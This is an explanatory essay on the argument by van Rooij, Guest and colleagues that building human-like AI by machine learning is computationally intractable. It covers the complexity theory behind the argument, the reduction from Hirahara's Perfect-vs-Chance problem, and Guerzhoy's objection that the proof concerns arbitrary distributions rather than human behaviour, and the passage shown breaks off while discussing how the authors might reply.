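# The argument that human-level AI cannot be built by machine learning at a feasible cost

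## What is claimed, and the ideas needed to follow it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a computer system with human-level ability across domains. A chess program can only play chess, while a person can also work out why the opponent has left the room in anger and later put the scene into a novel. Most companies that want to build AGI rely on machine learning, in which engineers run a procedure that adjusts a program until its output fits a large body of examples, instead of writing down rules for intelligent behaviour. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are made this way.

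Some researchers argue that human-level AI is possible in principle, but that producing it by machine learning would take an astronomical amount of time, computation or training examples. The best-known version of this argument is in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024). It is a proof in complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much time and memory a problem requires.

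The argument is directed against a project and a belief, both of which its proponents call AI-as-engineering. The project is to create AGI by machine learning. The belief is that this is feasible and, in its bolder form, that AGI is inevitable and close. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* has a similar target. The institute, a critic of the AI industry, complains that AGI is now presented as the next big step after language models, with little evidence of how large that step is. It cites a news report in which the head of Google DeepMind estimates that human-level AI is five to ten years away.

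A critic can refute the claim that AGI is inevitable by showing that nobody has a method guaranteed to produce it, but showing that AGI is infeasible requires ruling out every method, including those nobody has thought of yet. Van Rooij and colleagues try to draw both conclusions from one theorem. They argue that anyone who calls success inevitable must prove that a fast enough procedure exists and that the engineers have it. That demand seems fair, but it doesn't apply to an engineer who says only that success is likely, so the case against that engineer depends on the theorem itself.

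### Who makes the claim, and why

Iris van Rooij and Olivia Guest wrote the article with Federico Adolfi, Ronald de Haan, Antonina Kolokolova and Patricia Rich. The six authors work across cognitive science, computer science and philosophy. They grant computationalism, the view that human cognition is, or can be understood as, a form of computation, which many critics of AI refuse to do. If computationalism is right, then some program behaves as humans do, namely whichever one human minds are running. They deny that an engineer can find such a program by training, and they borrow the philosopher Jerry Fodor's remark that flying pigs are possible in principle too.

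The concession also serves their main purpose, which is to defend AI as a way to study the mind. The psychologist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote in 1983 that the field had two goals, to get computers to do smart things so that people don't have to, and to simulate people in order to find out how they work. Van Rooij and colleagues think the first goal has displaced the second. They want AI to supply concepts and proofs for theories of the mind again, and they blame its decline in that role on an attitude they call makeism. A makeist thinks that engineers can build cognition in a computer, and that building it is enough to explain it. Some makeists also think that cognition can't be explained without building it.

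The theorem counts only against the belief that engineers can build cognition. The authors have a separate objection to the belief that building cognition would explain it, and that objection would hold even if the theorem were wrong. Many different procedures can sort a list of names, and a computer, a brain, a group of people or a set of water pipes could carry out any of them. Someone who sees only the sorted list cannot tell which procedure produced it. In the same way, a machine that reproduced human behaviour perfectly might work quite differently from a human mind. A reader can therefore reject the proof and still accept much of what the authors say about psychology, or accept the proof without supporting their programme.

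The paper calls existing systems "decoys". A decoy looks enough like a mind that people draw conclusions about minds from it, but its behaviour differs widely from human behaviour when tested hard enough. The paper's main concern is fellow researchers who treat language models as models of human thought, or as substitutes for the people in psychological experiments. It extends its claim of infeasibility from whole minds to any substantial capacity, such as language, reasoning or perception, because each of these already draws on everything a person knows. It also argues that building a mind in pieces would not help. If engineers could train and join the pieces with a feasible amount of computation, they could build the whole mind that way, which the theorem rules out.

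The paper uses "human(-like or -level)" as a single term throughout, which is ambiguous because a system can be one without being the other. Human-like means behaving as humans do, errors included, and human-level means performing tasks as well as humans do. A pocket calculator exceeds the human level at multiplication but behaves nothing like a human doing it. The formal argument is about human-like behavior, although most public interest in AGI is in human-level performance.

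### How the authors have restated it

According to the 2024 article, any system made in the short run, "say, within the next few decades or so", is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind. Announcements from Radboud University in the Netherlands, where van Rooij and Guest work, give no time limit. In the 2024 announcement, which ScienceBlog reposted, van Rooij gives the example of a person in conversation, who may at any moment need something that someone explained half a lifetime ago and recalls it without effort. Guest adds that there will never be enough computing power to do the same by machine learning, because "we'd run out of natural resources long before we'd even get close".

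In 2026, Iris van Rooij and Guest repeated the claim as one of three warnings to psychologists. According to Radboud University's *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI*, van Rooij says that AI systems are not minds and that no amount of training will bring them near human-level cognition; at best it will yield a decoy. Guest warns that prediction is not explanation. People used tables to predict the tides long before anyone knew what caused them. The pair also warn that scientists cannot automate cognitive science. The occasion was their short article *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* (2026), in the journal *Current Directions in Psychological Science*. Its abstract describes the combination of psychology's weak theories and the AI field's habit of mistaking artefacts for minds as a "perfect storm", though it also says the two fields have a good deal to offer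 each other. For the claim about training, van Rooij cites earlier research, so the case still rests on the 2024 proof.

### Growth, and learning from samples

Complexity theorists study how the work needed to solve a problem grows as the input gets longer. A method runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length n, such as n² or n³. A problem is tractable if some polynomial-time method solves it, and intractable if none does. Theorists usually contrast polynomial growth with exponential growth, such as 2ⁿ, where each additional unit of input doubles the work.

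| n | n² | 2ⁿ | Time for 2ⁿ steps at a billion steps a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,024 | a millionth of a second |
| 50 | 2,500 | about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 13 days |
| 100 | 10,000 | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 40 trillion years |

Faster machines hardly help with the third column, since a computer a thousand times as fast can handle only about ten more units of input in the same time. But polynomial running times can also be long, and at modest input sizes they can even exceed exponential ones. For example, at n = 50, n¹⁰ is nearly ninety times as large as 2ⁿ.

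Suppose a learner must predict someone's yes-or-no choice from three yes-or-no facts about the situation. There are eight possible situations and 256 possible rules linking them to choices. After the learner has seen the choice in five of the situations, eight rules still fit. For each of the three remaining situations, four of those rules predict yes and four predict no, so the data alone give no reason to favor either answer. The learner can do better only if it prefers some rules to others before it has seen any data, and researchers call this preference its inductive bias. The examples come from a distribution, which assigns a probability to each possible example. A distribution is polynomial-time sampleable if a reasonably fast program can draw examples from it.

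Suppose a lamp is wired to some of fifty switches and lights when an odd number of the connected switches are on. There are 2⁵⁰ possible wirings. If the learner sets all the switches at random and notes whether the lamp is lit, each trial eliminates about half of the wrong wirings, and after sixty trials the chance that any wrong one still fits is below one in a thousand. So the learner needs very little data. Each trial gives an equation about which switches matter, and a program can solve the sixty equations together in roughly a hundred thousand steps. Checking every wiring against the data instead would take a fast computer weeks.

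The amount of data a learner needs and the amount of computation it needs are therefore different quantities. Learning can be easy even when there are a vast number of candidates, because a clever method may never look at most of them. A proof that a learning problem is intractable has to rule out all the clever methods at once.

### NP-hardness and reductions

Nobody can list all possible methods, so theorists argue indirectly, by comparing one problem with another. They begin with problems whose answers are easy to check. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, give the example of Sudoku, where filling in the grid can be hard but checking a completed one takes seconds. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives a larger example in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. Somebody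 at Meta must find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. A program can check a proposed group by looking up 44,850 pairs, but nobody knows a way to find such a group that is significantly faster than trying all the possible groups, and there are far too many to try.

NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a program can check in polynomial time, and P is the class of problems that a program can solve in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP. If P and NP are different, as most computer scientists believe, no NP-hard problem is tractable.

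A reduction shows that one problem is "at least as hard as" another. It is a procedure that turns any method for the first problem into a method for the second. For example, it is NP-hard to colour a map with three colours so that no two neighbouring countries match. Any such map can be translated into a timetabling problem, in which a university must fit its exams into three time slots so that no student has two at once. Each country becomes an exam, and each shared border becomes a student enrolled in both exams. A timetable without clashes then gives a colouring of the map, with slots for colours. A fast method for timetabling would therefore give a fast method for map colouring, so timetabling is NP-hard too. To show that a new problem is hard, one has to translate the old, hard problem into the new one, not the other way round. Van Rooij and colleagues argue in this way that a fast method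 for learning human behaviour from samples would yield a fast method for another problem, already known to be intractable.

All of this assumes that P and NP differ, which nobody has proved. Fortnow is sure that they do, and expects no proof in his lifetime, from people or machines. According to Basu and Sabin, Scott Aaronson, another complexity theorist, wrote in November 2026 that he now feels a proof "is not far". Two days earlier Anthropic had released a proof of the algebraic counterpart of the conjecture, which Fortnow explains in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026). So, if anything, the assumption looks safer than it did in 2024. Because learning programs may use randomness, the argument about AGI needs the slightly stronger assumption that randomness does not make NP-hard problems tractable either. Theorists widely believe that as well.

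"NP-hard" means that a problem has no polynomial-time method if P and NP differ, but not that it takes 2ⁿ steps. The standard NP-hard problem is 3-SAT, which is to decide whether a certain kind of logical formula with n variables can be made true. Theorists had derived many results from the exponential-time hypothesis, which holds that 3-SAT takes at least 2ᶜⁿ steps for some fixed c above zero. In October 2026 OpenAI proved the hypothesis false by giving a method whose number of steps grows more slowly than that, though still faster than any polynomial. Fortnow describes it in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The last column of the table above therefore can't be used to predict how long a particular NP-hard problem will take.

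### Worst case and average case

NP-hardness concerns the worst case. It means that every fast method fails on some inputs, which may be rare or common. The timetable problem is NP-hard, but it is trivial when there are 100 exams and a coin toss decides, for each pair, whether some student takes both. Four exams that all clash with one another cannot fit into three slots. Of the nearly four million ways to pick four exams, about 61,000 will on average clash completely, so a program finds one almost at once and reports that no timetable exists.

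Average-case hardness is hardness on typical inputs drawn from a stated distribution. Cryptographers need it because a code that is hard to break for only a few keys is not secure. It is harder to prove than worst-case hardness, and a proof for one distribution may not hold for another. Fortnow remarks that P and NP could differ while neural networks and programs for solving logical formulas "work just fine on the problems we actually care about". In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), he says we are running out of real-world problems for which we would still need P to equal NP. This is one theorist's impression, but it explains why so much of the dispute about AGI is about which distributions the proof covers.

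### Which sceptical claim this is

People who doubt that language models can reach the human level often mean different things. In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026), Michael Guerzhoy of the University of Toronto sorts their arguments into five groups by the kind of limit they invoke.

- **Not computable.** No computer program of any kind could produce human-level language. Arguments from Gödel's incompleteness theorems, such as the physicist Roger Penrose's, make this claim, which is a different one from van Rooij and colleagues'.
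- **Intractable to perform.** A suitable program exists, but running it would take too long. Guerzhoy reads Fodor this way, since Fodor held that human thought requires solving a problem that is intractable in general.
- **Not learnable.** A suitable program exists and runs fast enough, but no feasible amount of data would let a language model learn it.
- **Not representable.** Language models are the wrong kind of program. A much simpler model that looks only at a fixed number of preceding words cannot add two arbitrary whole numbers, however long it trains, and some critics take language models to be in the same position.
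- **Not a computation at all.** To expect human-level language from a computer is a category error.

Guerzhoy disputes that the 2024 proof is about human behaviour in particular, but calls it a paradigm case of a learnability argument. That classification fits because van Rooij and colleagues grant that cognition is computable, that the finished program can run in polynomial time, and that the engineer can use any class of programs thought rich enough for the job. The difficulty in their argument is therefore in finding the program, not running it. Guerzhoy's label needs adjusting, though, because he describes learnability in terms of feasible amounts of data, while the theorem is about time. As in the example of the lamp and its switches, a learner can have all the data it needs, but the search may still take a long time.

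Guerzhoy also thinks that assuming P and NP differ may beg the question. Human beings exist, and a physical process produced them. If producing creatures with human-level language is intractable, then either P equals NP or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth, and he finds the first easier to believe. This counts against the broad, unqualified claim in the 2024 article's abstract that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is intractable. It counts less against the theorem, which concerns a learner that must find a program from samples of behaviour. Evolution had no such samples to copy, and it did not have to succeed for every distribution it might be given.

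## The formal learning problem and the proof that it is intractable

A complexity proof needs a problem with an exact input and output, and "build a machine that behaves like a human" has neither. Van Rooij and colleagues therefore start from a thought experiment in which a fictional engineer, Dr. Ingenia, wants to build human-like AI by machine learning. Ingenia can sample human behaviour as often as time allows and must find a program that behaves in approximately the same way. The researchers call this problem AI-by-Learning, and their formal version defines what counts as a sample, a program and an approximation.

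### Situations, behaviours and chance

Each sample is a situation-behaviour pair (s, b), made up of a situation and something a human might do in it. The situation s is a string of n bits (zeros and ones), and the behaviour b is a string of m bits. This is hardly a restriction, since computers store text, sound and film in the same form. The question is how fast Ingenia's work must grow with the input length n, which increases as situations become richer. A typed message of 100 characters takes about 800 bits, and there are 2⁸⁰⁰ strings of that length, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. No data set can cover them all, so the program has to generalise.

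The pairs come from a distribution D. For every situation s, Bₛ is the set of behaviours that a human might display in it. This set is always smaller than B, the set of all possible behaviours, so in every situation there is something a human would not do. By assumption, Bₛ has the same number of members in every situation. A program that picks behaviours at random is therefore right with the same probability everywhere, |Bₛ|/|B|, where the bars stand for the number of members. If behaviours are nine bits long, there are 512 of them, and if 64 are acceptable in each situation, this probability is one in eight.

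Ingenia also chooses a class of programs to search, such as neural networks. The authors exclude only classes too limited to have any hope of success. The class must be at least as rich as simple neural networks in which signals flow one way, or logic circuits, or machines with finitely many internal states. The authors suspect that human cognition needs the full power of a general-purpose computer, because people can think an unlimited number of different thoughts and, with pen and paper, can in principle carry out any computation. The proof works without this stronger assumption. It limits the program's length to K, which represents the memory available for storing the program. Ingenia can buy more memory, but that only replaces K with a larger limit.

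With these pieces in place, the authors define AI-by-Learning as follows.

- **Given:** a whole number K and a way of sampling from D.
- **Task:** find a program A, of length at most K, that with probability at least δ(n) satisfies Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n), where s is a situation drawn from D.

The definition contains two different probabilities. The first, in the inequality, is the probability that the finished program A does something a human might do in a new situation. This must exceed chance by a margin of ε(n). The second, δ(n), is the probability with which the method must produce such a program. The method is allowed to fail sometimes because even a good one may draw an unlucky set of samples and return a bad program.

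Both quantities need only be non-negligible, which means that each stays above 1/nᵈ, for some fixed d, once n is large enough. If both equal 1/n² and situations are 100 bits long, the method may fail in 9,999 attempts out of 10,000. In the example where chance gives 12.5%, the program from a successful attempt has to behave acceptably in only 12.51% of situations.

### What the engineer gets for free

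That low bar is one of five concessions to Ingenia. Ingenia can also draw samples at random and without bias, and the data contain no noise, errors or irrelevant detail. Any method is allowed, including methods that don't exist yet and methods that nobody would call machine learning. Finally, a suitable program is guaranteed to exist, which follows from the earlier assumption of computationalism. Besides the program that human minds run, there may be many others that differ from it and still behave in a sufficiently human way.

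Real engineers work under worse conditions. They train their systems mostly on material scraped from the internet, often without knowing who produced a given piece of text or what situation prompted it. It is also not obvious where one behaviour ends and the next begins.

Van Rooij and colleagues infer that their result is a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task. They reason that if Ingenia cannot succeed with perfect data and a very low standard for success, a real company with messy data and high ambitions cannot either. This inference is sound if every difference between Ingenia's problem and the real one makes Ingenia's problem easier, as the five concessions all do. But the formal problem also requires one method that works on any distribution, and Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, objects that this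 requirement may make Ingenia's task harder than the real one.

The proof also allows Ingenia's class to contain only programs that run in polynomial time, so a critic cannot attribute the problem's hardness to the finished program being too slow to run.

### Perfect-vs-Chance

The paper shows that AI-by-Learning is hard by comparing it with a problem it calls Perfect-vs-Chance, which is used only because it is already known to be hard. The paper describes this problem as somewhat unnatural, with no special connection to human cognition.

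Suppose a machine prints strings of n bits, each followed by a label that is either 0 or 1. The machine is guaranteed to be one of two kinds, and the task is to find out which. In symbols, the input is a whole number k and a way to sample pairs (x, y) from a distribution D, where x has n bits and y has one. One of the following holds.

- **The perfect case.** Some efficient program M of size at most k predicts every label: Pr[M(x) = y] = 1.
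- **The chance case.** No program M of size at most k does appreciably better than a coin toss: Pr[M(x) = y] ≤ 1/2 + 1/2^(n^(1−δ)).

The δ in the second formula is an arbitrary constant between 0 and 1, fixed in advance. It is unrelated to the δ(n) of AI-by-Learning, which is the probability that a learning method succeeds. The term 1/2^(n^(1−δ)) is the small advantage over guessing that programs may still have in the chance case. When δ is 1/2, this term is 1/2^√n, which the following table compares with 1/n², a typical non-negligible quantity.

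| n | 1/n² | 1/2^√n |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 256 | 1 in 65,536 | 1 in 65,536 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | about 1 in 3.3 billion |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | about 1 in 1.3 × 10³⁰ |

At n = 100 the supposedly negligible term is larger than the other. Above n = 256 it is smaller, and it soon becomes too small to detect with any feasible number of observations. The proof uses only this behaviour for large n.

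The promise excludes everything between the two extremes, such as a machine whose labels a short program can predict 80% of the time. A method for Perfect-vs-Chance may give any answer about such a machine. The two remaining cases are still hard to tell apart, because the method isn't given the perfect program. If it were, a few hundred test samples would confirm that the program works. There are about 2ᵏ programs of size k, and someone who has tried a billion of them without success cannot tell whether the right one is among the rest or doesn't exist.

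### What Hirahara proved

That intuition is not a proof, because a clever method might find the right program without trying them one by one. *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* (Hirahara, 2022) provides the proof. Three decades earlier, the theorist Ker-I Ko had asked how hard it is to decide whether a short, efficient program fits a given list of labelled examples. Ko suspected that the problem was difficult to classify, and proved that a very common style of argument could never show it to be NP-hard. That style includes every proof that would still hold if all the computers involved could consult the same outside source of answers. Shuichi Hirahara, of the National Institute of Informatics in Tokyo, proved that the problem is NP-hard using a different style of argument.

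Hirahara proved that it is NP-hard to tell the perfect case from the chance case. The theorem is somewhat stronger than the version that van Rooij and colleagues use. In its chance case, even programs larger than k by a factor that grows slowly with n cannot predict the labels much better than chance, however long they run. The solver also gets more than samples, because the input includes the circuit that generates the data, a fixed piece of logic that turns coin tosses into labelled strings. The problem therefore remains hard even for someone who can inspect the circuit. Anyone with the circuit can also draw samples quickly, so D is polynomial-time sampleable.

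Hirahara builds the hard cases from a kind of encryption. Roughly, the construction starts with an NP-hard optimisation problem: meeting a set of conditions by selecting as few items as possible. Each item gets a long random string as its key. The labels are hidden in the examples so that a program can recover them only if it contains the keys of enough items to meet the conditions. If a few items are enough, a short program can hold their keys and predict every label. If many are needed, no short program can hold enough keys, and without them the labels look random. Most of the proof is devoted to showing that a small program cannot contain many random keys in compressed or disguised form.

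In the perfect case the labels follow a rule like that of the lamp and its switches, where the label depends on whether an odd number of certain bits in the string are 1. Hirahara notes that finding such a rule from data is easy, as it was for the lamp. The difficulty in Hirahara's theorem comes from the limit on program size, because it is hard to decide whether a rule that fits the data also has a short program. If there are a million switches and the lamp is wired to every third one, one line of code describes the wiring, but a haphazard wiring takes about a million bits to describe, one for each switch.

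The theorem is also conditional, like every NP-hardness result, and its exact condition depends on the kind of reduction. Hirahara's reduction has to be randomized because the keys are random. It converts one instance of a problem in NP into one instance of Perfect-vs-Chance in polynomial time, with a small probability of error. A fast method for Perfect-vs-Chance would therefore yield a fast randomized method for every problem in NP, though one that is occasionally wrong.

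Theorists call the class of problems that have such methods BPP, for bounded-error probabilistic polynomial time. A method of this kind errs on any input with probability at most one third, and repeating it and taking the majority answer makes the error as small as one likes. Hirahara's theorem implies that Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable if NP is not contained in BPP. This slightly stronger assumption is needed anyway when learning programs can use randomness, and the result requires no other. It implies that P and NP differ, because P is part of BPP. Nobody has proved the converse, but most theorists expect that P and BPP are the same class, which would make the two assumptions equivalent. *Non-Levin NP-Hardness of Implicit MCSP and PAC Learning under Few Assumptions* (Goldberg, Juvekar and Kabanets, 2026) proves NP-hardness for several related problems, but it assumes both that a very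 strong form of cryptography exists and that no system of logical proofs comes close to being the best possible.

### From a learner to a decision

Van Rooij and colleagues can now prove their main result, the Ingenia Theorem, which states that AI-by-Learning is intractable. They assume, for contradiction, that some method solves AI-by-Learning in polynomial time, and use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance. In the example of maps and timetables, the reduction translated one instance of a problem into one instance of another. Here it is a longer procedure that calls the supposed learner many times. It takes n, k and a distribution D over labelled strings as input, and proceeds as follows.

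1. Treat the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours. There are two behaviours, 0 and 1, and one of them is right, so chance is 1/2. Set the size limit K equal to k.
2. Run the learner on samples from D. It returns some program A.
3. Draw fresh samples from D and count how often A gives the right label.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a polynomial number of times, and keep the program with the best score.
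5. If the best program clearly beats chance, answer that this is the perfect case. Otherwise answer that it is the chance case.

The proof can use one-bit behaviours, even though they may seem a poor stand-in for human conduct, because a method that solves AI-by-Learning in general must also solve its simplest instances. Showing that no method can solve some of these instances is therefore enough to prove that no general method exists.

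Suppose first that the perfect case holds, so some program of size at most k predicts every label. A suitable program then exists, as AI-by-Learning guarantees, so in each run the learner must return, with probability at least δ(n), a program that is right with probability at least 1/2 + ε(n). Over enough runs it almost certainly does so at least once, and the test in step 3 detects it. Even an imperfect program with a detectable advantage over chance is enough to identify the perfect case, because the promise rules out everything between perfection and chance.

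In the chance case, no program of the permitted size meets the bar, so the guarantee behind AI-by-Learning fails and the learner may return anything. The procedure still works. It can discard any output longer than K and cut off any run that takes longer than the learner's normal running time. Any program that remains has length at most K, which equals k, and under the promise no program of that size is right with probability above 1/2 + 1/2^(n^(1−δ)), however the learner found it. The only remaining risk is that a worthless program scores well by luck, and a large enough test makes that risk as small as desired.

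The test has to use fresh samples because a program can store examples that the learner has already seen. A program that stored a few hundred labelled examples would score perfectly on those and guess on everything else.

The procedure has to run A on every test sample, so it takes polynomial time only if A does. The paper says that it allows candidate programs to be fast but does not require it, yet this step relies on A being fast. The perfect program must also fit within the limit K when written in Ingenia's chosen language. Switching to another general-purpose programming language adds at most a fixed number of symbols, and the extra factor in Hirahara's chance case leaves room for them. Circuits can need more space than programs, but Hirahara proves separately that learning small circuits is NP-hard.

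### A worked example

Suppose the learner succeeds in one run out of ten, so δ(n) is 0.1, and that after a successful run its program is right 55% of the time, so ε(n) is 0.05. The probability that ten runs all fail is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, which is too often. With 44 runs it falls to 0.9⁴⁴, just under 1%, so the probability of getting at least one good program is about 99%.

The procedure must then recognise it. In the chance case, every program is right 50% of the time, apart from a negligible excess, so the procedure can count a program as better than chance if it scores above 52.5%, halfway between 50% and 55%. With only 100 test samples, random guessing would often pass, since a fair coin often lands heads 53 or more times out of 100. Hoeffding's inequality gives a sufficient number of samples. If t is the number of test samples, the probability that a program's score exceeds its true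 accuracy by 2.5 percentage points or more is at most e^(−2t × 0.025²), and the same bound holds for the probability that the score is too low by that much. The bound falls to 1% at about 3,700 samples.

That is enough for one program, but the procedure keeps the best score from 44. In the chance case, it would give a wrong answer if even one program scored well by luck, and 44 risks of up to 1% each can add up to 44%. For the total risk to stay within 1%, each program's risk must be at most 1% divided by 44. This takes about 6,700 samples, less than twice the earlier number, because the bound shrinks exponentially as t grows. The procedure can test all 44 programs on the same batch of samples if it draws the batch after the last run.

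With these numbers, the procedure gives the right answer about 99% of the time in either case. In the chance case, it errs only if one of the 44 programs passes its test by luck. In the perfect case, it errs if every run fails or if the good program fails its test by bad luck, which adds only about 0.02% to the total.

The advantages in the theorem may be much smaller than 5%, and they may shrink as n grows. If δ(n) and ε(n) are both 1/n, the same calculation gives about 4,600 runs and a batch of 26 million test samples at n = 1,000. At n = 2,000 it gives twice as many runs and slightly more than four times as many samples. Both counts grow like fixed powers of n, so if the learner runs in polynomial time, the whole procedure does too.

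This is why the definition requires both quantities to be non-negligible. If the learner's advantage over chance were 1/2^√n instead of 1/n, the test at n = 1,000 would need nearly 3 × 10²⁰ samples, and the number would grow faster than any polynomial. The procedure would still be correct but too slow to produce the contradiction the proof needs, so this method of proof does not allow a lower bar.

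### What the two reductions establish together

Van Rooij and colleagues present the result as a proof by contradiction. If AI-by-Learning were tractable, Perfect-vs-Chance would be tractable too, but Hirahara's theorem implies that it is not. They describe Ingenia's goal as "possible in principle but provably infeasible", but their proof is conditional. It shows that no polynomial-time method solves AI-by-Learning if NP is not contained in BPP. Few theorists would dispute that assumption, so the condition weakens the argument only slightly.

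Together, the reductions turn a fast learner into a fast solver for every problem in NP. For the university that wants to fit its exams into three slots, a chain of translations ending with Hirahara's turns the list of exams and students into a circuit that outputs labelled strings. Ingenia's learner trains on these strings as if they were situations and human responses. If one of its programs then predicts new labels clearly better than chance, the exams fit into three slots. If none does, they almost certainly don't. A learner that could do this for every university would be a fast randomized method for an NP-hard problem, and the proof assumes that no such method exists.

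The example also shows that the theorem rules out a single method that succeeds on every distribution for which a program of size K would be enough, including distributions that encode exam timetables. The appendix to the 2024 article, as Guerzhoy quotes it, requires the learner to succeed "regardless of the distribution D". The theorem implies that any particular fast method fails on some of these distributions, but not which ones. The authors and their critics mainly dispute whether the distribution of human behaviour is one of them.

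## Whether the proof is about human behaviour

The journal *Computational Brain & Behavior* published the proof in September 2024. Less than two months later, Guerzhoy (2024) objected to it in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*, and the same journal has since accepted a later version of that paper. Guerzhoy argues that human behaviour is one particular distribution, which the proof never deals with. He does not dispute Hirahara's theorem, and he agrees that a method able to learn from any distribution would solve Perfect-vs-Chance.

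### Where the meaning of D changes

In the article by van Rooij and colleagues, D stands for the source of the engineer's examples. The table traces D from the opening scenario to the conclusions.

| Place in the article | What D is |
|---|---|
| Dr. Ingenia's scenario | The behaviours that humans may display in different situations |
| The guarantee that a suitable program exists | The output of one person's cognition, or of a finite group's |
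| The informal problem | "A distribution" that the program must resemble in order to be human-like |
| The formal problem | "A distribution", with no condition that ties it to people |
| Perfect-vs-Chance | Any distribution of labelled strings that keeps the promise |
| The proof | The distribution from an arbitrary instance of Perfect-vs-Chance, which the learner receives as its data |
| The conclusions | Human behaviour |

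The change comes with the formal problem, and it is easy to miss because the wording is nearly the same. Both versions of the problem start by giving the engineer a way to sample from a distribution. In the informal version, the only distribution is human behaviour, and Ingenia can draw from it. In a formal problem, whatever follows the word "given" is the input, and a method solves the problem only if it works on every permitted input. A method for adding two given numbers, for example, has to work for any two numbers. A method for AI-by-Learning likewise has to work for every distribution for which a short enough program exists, whether or not the distribution has anything to do with people.

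The set Bₛ changes meaning too. The article introduces it as the set of human-like behaviours in situation s, but in the proof it contains whichever label, 0 or 1, goes with the string s.

The proof works only with the wider meaning. Suppose Ingenia has a method that learns human behaviour well but nothing else. The procedure in the proof applies this method to labelled strings that encode a university's exam timetable. The method isn't guaranteed to work on such strings, so it may return a useless program even when a perfect one exists. The procedure would then wrongly report the chance case, and the contradiction the proof depends on would not arise. Guerzhoy thinks that if anyone ever finds a method for learning human behaviour, it will probably be limited in this way.

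So D can have either meaning, but the argument depends on both. The reduction works if D is arbitrary, but the problem is then the general one of learning a function from examples, and "AI-by-Learning" is a misleading name for it. The name fits if D is human behaviour, but nobody has shown that Perfect-vs-Chance reduces to that problem. Theorists already knew that no fast method can learn every function. Guerzhoy cites Leslie Valiant's 1984 paper, which founded the mathematical study of learning.

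### Two tasks that the same argument would rule out

Guerzhoy tests the argument by replacing AGI with the task of classifying photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection whose best-known version has 1,000 categories. Each photograph is a situation, and its category is a behaviour. Ingenia now wants a program that names the right category somewhat more often than the one time in 1,000 expected by chance. The formal definition and the reduction still apply, because neither depends on what the strings stand for. The argument would therefore imply that learning to classify ImageNet photographs is intractable. But Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton reported in 2012 that they had trained a neural network to do it.

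The same substitution works with a simpler task, telling bright images from dark ones. A program can do this by adding up the brightness of all the pixels and comparing the total with a cut-off. The learner only has to find the cut-off, and it can choose any value between the brightest image labelled "dark" and the darkest one labelled "bright". After 530 random examples, there is a 99% probability that its program is right about at least 99% of new images, whatever collection the images come from. Yet a fast program can sample these labelled images too, so the argument that learning human behaviour is intractable would also imply that learning to tell bright images from dark ones is intractable.

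The second task avoids an objection to the ImageNet example. Van Rooij and colleagues cite research on the failures of neural networks as models of human vision, so they might deny that any network has really learned to recognise objects, but they could hardly deny that a program can learn to detect brightness. The two examples show that "no method can learn every distribution" does not imply "no method can learn this one", though they don't show that the Ingenia Theorem is false.

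### Why the theorem is not a lower bound

Complexity theorists often find easy special cases of hard problems. Satisfiability, for example, is the problem of deciding whether a logical formula can be made true. It is NP-hard in its standard version, 3-SAT, where each condition in the formula has three alternatives, but easy in 2-SAT, where each has only two.

Suppose a host requires that Ann or Bob comes to dinner, and that Bob or Carol stays away. If Ann stays away, Bob must come, and if Bob comes, Carol must stay away. With two alternatives per condition, every assumption leads to a single chain of consequences like this one. If the chain leads to a contradiction, the host tries the opposite assumption, and if that fails too, no guest list works. If the chain ends without a contradiction, the host keeps those decisions and moves on to the remaining guests. With a hundred guests, a computer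 has to follow at most two hundred chains. With three alternatives per condition, ruling out one still leaves two, so the computer may have to try combinations of choices, and the number of combinations can grow exponentially.

Satisfiability in general is NP-complete, which means that it is NP-hard and also belongs to NP. But the problem is easy for a host whose conditions all have two alternatives. The example shows that a special case need not be as hard as the general problem. It is limited as a comparison for human behaviour, because theorists have proved that 2-SAT is easy and nobody has proved that human behaviour is easy to learn.

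Van Rooij and colleagues claim that their theorem gives a reliable lower bound on the difficulty of the real task. To prove such a bound, they would have to translate a problem known to be hard into the problem of learning human behaviour. Treating human behaviour as one of the many distributions that a general learner must handle is a translation in the opposite direction. It shows that human behaviour is at most as hard to learn as an arbitrary distribution, just as 2-SAT is at most as hard as satisfiability in general. The concessions to Ingenia don't change this, so the theorem establishes no lower bound on the engineer's problem.

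A further difficulty is that the standard of success is low. A program passes if it does somewhat better than random choice at picking behaviours a human might display. Suppose the behaviours are typed replies of up to 100 characters. A random string is almost never something a person would type, whereas "Sorry, what do you mean?" is a possible reply to many messages. A program that gives this reply to everything passes easily, and a learner could find such a reply by looking for common ones in the samples. So if D is human conversation, AI-by-Learning as formally defined is easy. This trick fails on Hirahara's strings because both labels must be almost equally common in the hard cases. Otherwise a simple count would distinguish the perfect case from the chance case.

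Van Rooij and colleagues nevertheless conclude that existing AI systems fail to meet even this low standard. They reason that engineers either use a fast procedure or cut a slow one short, so the resulting system cannot have solved an intractable problem. A fast procedure must fail on some distributions, but human conversation need not be one of them. A program with a single stock reply already meets the standard for human conversation.

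### What the authors can say in reply

As of December 2026, van Rooij and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply to Guerzhoy. *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, the 2026 article by van Rooij and Guest, restates the theorem and adds that the sun will die out before anyone creates AGI by machine learning. Neither the article nor Radboud University's announcement of it mentions Guerzhoy's objection. Van Rooij and colleagues could still answer it in two ways.

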